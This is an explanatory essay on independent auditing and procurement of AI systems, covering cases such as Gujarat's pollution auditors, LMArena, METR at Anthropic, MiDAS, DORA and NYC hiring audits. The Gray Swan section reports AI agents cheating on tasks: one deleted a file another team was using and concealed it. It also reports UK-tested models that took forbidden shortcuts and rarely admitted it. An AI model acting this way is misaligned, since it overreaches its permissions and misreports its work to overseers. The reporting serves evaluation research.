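The best evidence on what happens when somebody else pays the auditor comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants that are likely to pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their emissions. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They picked 233 at random for a new system, which differed in four ways:

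- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back and repeated about 20% of the auditors' measurements, which the researchers chose at random.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings for particulates (fine dust and soot) clustered just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than who the auditors were.

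The plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show which had the largest effect.

### How far the Gujarat results transfer

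Some AI tests are like pollution readings, in that they have a right answer and a second person can repeat them. For example, an evaluator that scores a dated version of a model on fixed questions can give another evaluator a random fifth of the questions to rerun. Judgments about risk are much harder to repeat. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies has run ahead of the science, because the companies do not make standardized safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify.

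Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants, which is probably why honest readings led to cleaner air. A customer can punish a vendor mainly by leaving, and high switching costs weaken that threat. Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors, but only a few organizations can evaluate the most advanced models in depth, and a newly assigned one might spend months learning how a company works.

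The size of the Gujarat effect is also a poor guide to AI because those auditors were reporting false numbers, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators do so. AI evaluators are more likely to test what the vendor suggests or leave an embarrassing result out of the summary, and repeat measurements would not reveal either problem.

The design would fit a purchase like Ontario's quite well, because the task was narrow, there were many vendors, and Supply Ontario could have refused to list a vendor that failed. Supply Ontario let the vendors run their own scribes on the recordings. It could instead have charged each vendor the same fee, assigned testers at random to run the scribes on a larger set of recordings, and had a second tester repeat some of the work.

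### The leaderboard dispute

Public leaderboards are the easiest outside evaluations for customers to find. LMArena, a site where visitors vote between anonymous answers, is free to read. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site favored large vendors, because a few of them could privately test many versions of a model there, then publish one score and withdraw the rest. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

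Publishing only the best score from several versions can raise a vendor's score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance variation in the votes typically moves each one's score up or down by 10 points. The best of the 27 will score about 20 points too high on average. An AI scribe vendor that runs each recording five times and submits the best attempt creates the same problem.

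Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with public weights together received about 30%. Vendors can learn from this data what voters like. When the researchers trained a model mostly on data from the site, its win rate on a test with questions like the site's rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that LMArena's policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024. It said that any vendor could submit more versions, and that one vendor's choice to do so was not unfair to the others. It also called the paper's simulation unrealistic and pointed out that released models keep collecting votes. Those later votes do reduce the error from luck. If luck made a version's score 20 points too high after 3,000 votes, and the version then collected 27,000 more,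 its final score would be only about 2 points too high. But new votes don't remove the advantage of knowing the voters' tastes.

When Meta released Llama 4, it promoted a score that put the model second on the LMArena leaderboard, but the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version released to customers later ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

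Both sides of the dispute had commercial interests. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard. LMArena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company in 2025, and started selling evaluations to model developers and other businesses that September. By January 2026, when investors valued it at $1.7 billion, it reported that these sales were running at more than $30 million a year. LMArena therefore earns money from vendors whose models it ranks, and it publishes the rankings for free.

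### What outside testers may see and publish

An evaluator needs the vendor's permission to get access to anything beyond the vendor's public product. Even for the public product, contract terms like Cohere's and Google Cloud's can block some outside tests.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms for testing its models before release. Outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements and get early versions of a model. Some also get versions with fewer safeguards, or can read the model's full reasoning, which customers usually can't see. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money or free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the result.

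OpenAI reviews and approves outside testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under the contract excerpts it has released, testers need written approval to publish, and anything they produce with an unreleased model is confidential. The contract's terms are also confidential. A company could use its power to correct factual errors to dispute an unwelcome finding, though several testers have published their own reports under these rules. One excerpt exempts research on models already on general sale, which are the ones customers buy.

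Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced that it was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, "employee-like access" to the company. Six people from METR received company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis.

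Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, partly because AI now helps with the research. METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

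Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work, only free tokens. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR's central estimate was that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

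Readers can't check much of this, so they have to trust METR's judgment. One reason to trust it is that METR published a disagreement with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

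An evaluator that takes no money may still want to be invited back. AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations, and Transluce follows it in its own policy. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Its check on evaluators' employment also misses recent jobs and pending job offers. His earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes a revolving door between the Forum's members, AI companies and a small circle of charities. These ties show that evaluators could be biased, but they don't show that any particular finding was wrong. Random assignment would address the concern about future access, since a favorable evaluation wouldn't improve an evaluator's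 chance of being invited back.

In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to have Accenture, the consulting firm, place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it concedes that pooled or government money would be better. Neither kind of fund exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code and belongs to Anthropic's partner network, so it would be evaluating its own client, supplier and partner. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among evaluators' requirements,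 including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

### Levels of assurance

An audit may be called independent whether the auditor read the company's documents or inspected its servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the company is.

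At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best current practice and recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI in general. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. Auditors would take still less on trust at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither level is feasible yet. METR's work inside Anthropic, which included interviews and internal data, seems to have some features of AAL-2.

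To protect auditors' independence, the paper also recommends that they disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It proposes standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, much as random assignment did in Gujarat. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of the paper's contributors work at organizations that might carry out these audits, including METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in the market they propose, but they also know better than most people how these arrangements work.

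### What a safety audit tells a customer

Auditors can answer some questions about a model developer that no customer could answer alone. For example, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check whether a company protects user data from theft. A hospital that sends patient records to a model needs this protection but cannot inspect the vendor's servers. The audits would also cover unintended behavior, including harm from an unreliable system.

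But the hospital's AI scribe includes the scribe vendor's instructions, the microphone in the consulting room and the doctors' habits as well as the model. An excellent audit of Anthropic or OpenAI could still fail to measure how often the scribe gets a drug wrong. Even evaluations of a finished product may not carry over from one hospital to another, as with Epic's sepsis model.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when they change. A customer could repeat its own tests when a finding lapsed, provided the vendor had told the auditor about the change.

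Customers can share the work with outside evaluators, who are better placed to check security, the developer's internal practices and rare but serious failures. A customer can learn most about accuracy by testing the system on a few hundred of its own documents. Customers that treat a safety audit as proof of accuracy would end up testing less than if there had been no audit.

### Gray Swan's cheating test

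In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, published safety results that many customers could use directly. One of the 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

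A customer's own test could easily miss this by checking only whether the agent had freed enough space. The benchmark covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. The table shows results for eight of the 20 models on the tracker, including several that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
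|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could come from a single scenario, so customers shouldn't choose between them based on it. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is too large for that, since Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8%. The three Google models also differ so much that a model's developer is a poor guide to how it behaves.

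The scores do not predict how often an agent would cheat on a particular company's work, but they show the company what to look for and which models need closer supervision. The AI Security Institute found the same kind of behavior in harder tests of hacking ability, where all five models it examined took forbidden shortcuts. When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, they admitted less than half the time that it was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute used an AI monitor to find the cheating and warned that the monitor may have missed some.

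Gray Swan gives the tracker away and earns its money from other work. Its *Research-First AI Security* advertises testing and security products for companies that use AI and for the labs that build it. *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers labs findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document a developer publishes about a new model. Like LMArena, Gray Swan therefore ranks the kind of companies it sells to. Its security business might also gain from alarming results, so its incentives are mixed.

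Gray Swan has a personal tie to OpenAI, whose model came first. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. There is no sign that this affected the scores, and Anthropic's models also did well. But outsiders can't rerun the test, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. A check like Gujarat's would suit this case. Gray Swan could give a random fifth of the scenarios, in confidence, to an evaluator with no ties to the vendors, which could rerun them and publish any differences.

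## Audit rights, disclosure duties and other remedies

Gray Swan could rank AI agents without seeing any vendor's records. An audit depends on those records, and the vendor can refuse to supply them unless a contract or law requires it to.

### What an audit clause has to settle

An audit right entitles the customer to carry out an audit or appoint someone else to do it. If a contract grants only "reasonable audit rights", the two sides will probably argue over the details when the customer first tries to use those rights.

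| Question | What the customer needs | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| What may the auditor examine? | Logs, version records, the vendor's test results and a chance to run test cases | The vendor sends a security certificate, which shows nothing about accuracy |
| Who does it? | The customer or a tester it chooses | The vendor picks a lenient tester |
| How often? | On a schedule, and after a serious error | The only audit goes out of date at the next model update |
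| Who pays? | The customer, unless the system fails | Small customers never use the right |
| What follows a failure? | A refund, a deadline and then a free exit | The customer has a bad report and the same contract |

A clause for a shop whose AI agent bills by the resolution might read:

> For 12 months the vendor will keep each conversation the system handles for the customer, with the model version that answered and the outcome the vendor recorded. Every six months, and after any error that harms someone, the customer or a tester it chooses may read these records, run up to 2,000 test cases for free and question the vendor's engineers. The customer must give ten working days' notice. The tester will protect the vendor's secrets but may give the customer every result. The customer pays the tester, but if more than 5% of at least 300 randomly chosen resolutions are wrong, the vendor will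 pay the tester instead, refund the same share of its charges since the last audit and fix the fault within 30 days. If the system also fails the next audit, the customer may end the contract immediately without a fee and take its records in a format that other software can read.

Reading 300 conversations at three minutes each takes 15 hours and costs $600 at $40 an hour. With a sample of that size, a vendor whose true error rate is 4% would fail about one audit in seven by chance, while one with an 8% rate would nearly always fail. The customer can therefore leave only after two failures in a row, which would happen to the 4% vendor about one time in 50.

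A refund needs to cover all the overcharges since the last audit. Suppose a vendor overcharges by $1,000 a month, and the customer checks one month in three and recovers only that month's overcharge. The vendor repays $1,000 and keeps $2,000. To remove the gain, the customer would have to recover either all three months' overcharges or three times the amount it found.

### Trade secrets and other customers' data

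Vendors' objection that audits expose trade secrets is a weak reason to refuse most of what the clause covers. The conversations already belong to the customer's business, and testing the outputs shows how often the system is wrong without revealing how it works. Version records and internal test results are more sensitive, but a tester under a confidentiality agreement could read them and report only the conclusions, much as METR did at Anthropic.

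The objection about other customers is stronger. Many customers share the same servers, so an auditor inspecting those servers for one customer might see another's records. Audits also take up the vendor's time. If 2,000 customers each needed two days of an engineer's help a year, the vendor would need about 18 full-time engineers for audits alone.

The usual compromise is an independent auditor who reports to many customers. If the 2,000 customers formed groups of 50, the vendor would face 40 audits instead of 2,000, and each customer would pay $400 towards a $20,000 audit. A pooled audit works well for things the customers have in common, such as security, version records and the rule for counting resolutions, but it can't show whether the agent applies a particular shop's refund policy correctly.

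### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency bought the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) without arranging for anyone independent to check its decisions. MiDAS went live in October 2013 and looked for mismatches between what employers reported and what claimants had told the agency. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020) that when MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and made a finding of fraud by default if no answer came within 10 days online or 14 days on paper. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even when the claimant indicated that they had not lied on purpose. Patti Jo Cahoo, who missed a questionnaire posted to her online account, got a bill for $34,475, of which $28,380 was a penalty.

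The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93% of the time, came from an early review of some of the 53,633 cases it had flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 it had passed to an investigator, according to the Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). That is about 70% overall.

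In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been fairly good at finding overpayments, and might have passed a test of that ability. But the agency used it to accuse people of fraud, so an audit had to test whether those accusations were correct. Reviewing 20 computer-only findings chosen at random would have been enough, because the reviewer could have expected to reverse about 17. At two hours a file and $40 an hour, the review would have cost $1,600. The state instead refunded more than $20.8 million and later agreed to a $20 million settlement, which Carr (2024) describes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

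In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026), Kim and Kesari fault the MiDAS contracts for having no meaningful provision for independent performance audits. Their account is imprecise in places, giving the price of the first contract as both $47 million and $52 million, but the court's account of the contracts supports the main point. The consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had promised "independent oversight" of things critical to "on-time delivery". An agency manager testified that the firm mainly kept the project on schedule and on budget, and made sure that MiDAS did what the agency had asked for.

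A right to inspect the vendor's software would not have solved this, because the agency already knew how the fraud rules worked. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, coded the rules, but the agency alone controlled them. The agency had also been warned. CSG had recommended that examiners review the system's decisions, although it had also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded", as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted in a second opinion in 2021. Government Technology reported that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before they stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The Michigan Office of the Auditor General published its report on the system, *Michigan Integrated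 Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), six months later. The agency needed an outside reviewer with the power to stop the launch.

The failure cost the contractors little. Four claimants settled with them for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The state kept extending FAST's contract year by year, including a $4.28 million extension in 2020, as Bridge Michigan reported in *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). A former agency director acknowledged that the state was poorly placed to replace FAST by the time that extension ran out. The agency's supervisors also escaped liability, because an appeals court found the plaintiffs had not shown a breach of clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The contract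 for a replacement system from Deloitte was priced at about $78 million over ten years and again lacked meaningful provision for independent audits, according to Kim and Kesari.

### Audit rights for banks in the EU

Financial firms in the EU don't have to bargain for an audit right when they buy technology services that support their critical or important functions. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires contracts for those services to include one. The requirement probably covers an outside model that decides on loans but not a tool that drafts marketing emails.

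Under DORA, the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator get "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", according to the legal text reprinted in Advisera's *Article 30*. Other contract terms may not limit the use of those rights, and the vendor must cooperate fully. The more detailed rules in Springlex's *Article 8 Contractual clauses* add a right to perform tests. A bank could therefore hardly accept a benchmarking ban like Cohere's for a critical system unless the contract made an exception. Contracts must also provide for an exit with a transition period during which the vendor keeps supplying the service, as *Preamble 71 To 80, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* explains.

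The rules allow for vendors' objections. If an audit would affect other clients' rights, the firm and the vendor can agree on another form of assurance. EIOPA, the EU's supervisor for insurance and pensions, has confirmed that firms can audit a vendor themselves, appoint someone else or pool their audits. According to AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, very small firms may agree to an independent auditor appointed by the vendor, but they must still be able to get the information they need from that auditor. This arrangement is cheap, but it creates the same conflict of interest that corrupted pollution readings in Gujarat.

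Secrecy laws can still limit customers' access. EIOPA's *DORA 134* records a question about Finnish telecom operators, which the questioner believed could not legally give customers the access that DORA requires. EIOPA rejected the question.

DORA provides the strongest audit right available to any large group of AI customers, but firms do not necessarily use it. Each firm decides how often to audit based on risk. A small insurer with one AI supplier may reasonably conclude that a pooled report every few years is enough, even though the model behind the service changes several times a year.

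### US bank guidance after 2026

US regulators never gave banks a comparable legal right, but they did tell banks to check the models they bought. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, became the standard reference. Under it, banks were to expect vendors to monitor their products' performance and disclose the results to clients. A bank could point to the guidance when a vendor refused.

In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats the validation of vendor products, by the bank or by outsiders, as an important part of managing risk. It acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, and advises banks to understand how a vendor's model works and keep checking its results against what actually happened. But the guidance has three limits:

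- It isn't enforceable, and examiners will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.
- The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks are the ones most likely to rely on a vendor's word.
- It leaves out generative AI and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. It also leaves out systems that only follow fixed rules, so a bank's version of MiDAS would not have been covered either.

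The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for those systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence" after an executive order that renamed AI. The framework's 16 components include vendor risk, testing and independent challenge, and it suggests more independent validation where a failure would do more harm. But according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no new expectations or enforceable standards.

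State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. In the same period, their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. An examiner's question can push a bank to test its AI, since somebody has to prepare an answer, but it gives the bank less leverage over a vendor than a rule would. In the study of US cities, the IT director who turned down a vendor for keeping its performance data secret could point to a binding requirement.

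### Rules for public buyers

Governments can write audit rights into their own contracts without passing a law, but the contracts that states have signed contain few of them. Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77% were boilerplate and 5.3% dealt with transparency, including audit rights and reporting. That is about 200 transparency provisions, or slightly less than one per contract. The share of contracts with a useful audit clause could be considerably lower than this average suggests, because some contracts may have several transparency provisions and others none, and a right to audit a vendor's invoices isn't a right to test its model.

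States also adopt each other's contract terms. In an older collection of more than 600 state AI contracts, over four in five came from a purchasing program in which one state negotiates and others join. The average contract ran for seven years. A missing audit clause can therefore affect dozens of buyers for years, but a state that added a good one would help them all, which makes this one of the few cases where free-riding benefits customers.

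In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum on buying AI (M-25-22) that directs federal agencies to include contract terms letting them regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance. Contracts must also protect agencies from lock-in, for example by making data and models portable and prices transparent. National security systems are exempt. A second memorandum in December 2025, written mainly to keep political bias out of language models, directed agencies to obtain basic documentation on the models they buy. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs contracts that many agencies share, proposed a standard AI clause for those contracts.

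In the EU, public buyers can use model contract clauses, updated in 2025, with a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other AI. The full version covers audits, but using it is voluntary. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists the EU clauses alongside an Australian set and the GovAI Coalition's template, and warns that demands vendors can't meet may prolong a negotiation or cause it to fail. It recommends that customers buying a finished product compare the vendor's standard license with their own requirements. A small town buying a chatbot may be unable to do more than make that comparison, because the vendor doesn't need the sale.

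### What vendors must disclose

Disclosure duties cost the customer less than audits because the vendor does the work. In the lemons experiment, even an incomplete accuracy score helped buyers choose better systems, as long as weak ones weren't too common.

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest disclosure duty. Vendors of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, must supply instructions stating the accuracy they measured, how they measured it and the conditions that could lower it. Where appropriate, they must also report performance for particular groups of people. This would fill the largest gap in the GovAI fact sheets. But an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Customers also can't choose the test, so a vendor could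 measure accuracy on clean data, describe the method honestly and still leave a hospital with little idea of how the system will do on its own records.

Since August 2025 the Act has also required developers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. A company that makes an AI scribe can learn more about the underlying model, but the clinic that buys the scribe doesn't get the same right. Most scribes and customer-service agents are probably not high-risk under the Act, so their buyers will gain little from it even in 2028.

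US hospitals already had something similar for predictive models. Under a federal rule that took effect in 2025, vendors of certified health-record software must show users 31 facts about each predictive model they supply, including how well it performed in tests. For some of the most useful facts, such as results on data not used in developing the model, the vendor may state that no information is available. A hospital should treat that answer as bad news, though the experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that many won't. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping these disclosures as part of a wider cut to the certification rules.

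### The right to leave

The EU's Data Act limits switching costs. It has applied since September 2025 to cloud services, including software that vendors run for their customers, so it should cover most hosted AI. A vendor can require no more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can take its data in a common machine-readable format. Vendors may currently charge only what the switch costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge for it.

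Fees are usually a small part of the cost of switching. If the Act cut the switching cost in the earlier example from $300,000 to $240,000, the $50,000 test of the alternatives would still lose money on average. The company would save on fees and data transfer, but it would still have to pay to rebuild what it had built around the old system. The Act also lets vendors withhold data about the inner workings of a service if releasing it would reveal trade secrets. Services built mostly to order for one customer are exempt from some of the technical duties, and this exemption may cover the managed agents that are hardest to leave.

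The saving could persuade a company to leave if it would otherwise pay a high exit fee for a large store of documents. Customers with a simple API connection have little to gain, because they could already leave easily.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 for a first violation to $1,500 for later ones.

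The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. The audit also need not examine whether the tool picks people who do the job well, so an employer could comply every year without learning whether it does.

Few employers visibly complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Employers that published nothing did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided for themselves that their tool doesn't "substantially assist" the decision. An outsider cannot tell these employers from those that are ignoring the law.

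Enforcement did little to resolve this. The city relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software rejected them. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

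Kim and Kesari conclude that the law proves a disclosure mandate is feasible, but that governments should tie such duties to purchases, where they have direct leverage. The first conclusion seems generous, since the law produced only 18 reports. The second is more convincing, because a public agency knows which systems it buys and can withhold payment until it receives the report.

### Causes and remedies

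| Obstacle | Remedies that address it | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor holds the logs and version records | Audit clauses, DORA | Customers outside finance with little bargaining power |
| The contract forbids testing or publishing | DORA's testing right, limits on gag clauses in health records | Most other business customers |
| The vendor shows only its good results | The AI Act, the US rule on predictive models | Buyers of systems that aren't high-risk |
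| Leaving costs too much | The Data Act, DORA's exit terms | Customers whose main cost is rebuilding |
| The vendor pays the evaluator | Pooled payment | Everyone, since no such fund exists for AI |
| A test costs more than it is worth to one customer | Pooled audits, shared contracts | Customers with unusual documents or tasks |

None of these remedies deals with a vendor that recommends a larger model than the customer needs. An audit would only confirm that the vendor ran the expensive model and counted the tokens correctly.

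Audit rights and disclosure duties also change little for managers who would be embarrassed by a bad result, or for hospitals that read a damning study and keep the old model. Michigan's agency had the rules of its system, a consultant's recommendations and an internal lawyer's objections, and it carried on for almost two years. More information would have made little difference unless someone had been required to act on it.

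Kim and Kesari's proposal for state contracts comes closest to giving buyers a reason to test. They want public buyers to sign shorter contracts and refuse to renew them unless test results justify it ("no test, no renewal"). The manager who chose the system would then need a test to keep it, but would also have a reason to choose an easy one, so someone else should write the test questions.
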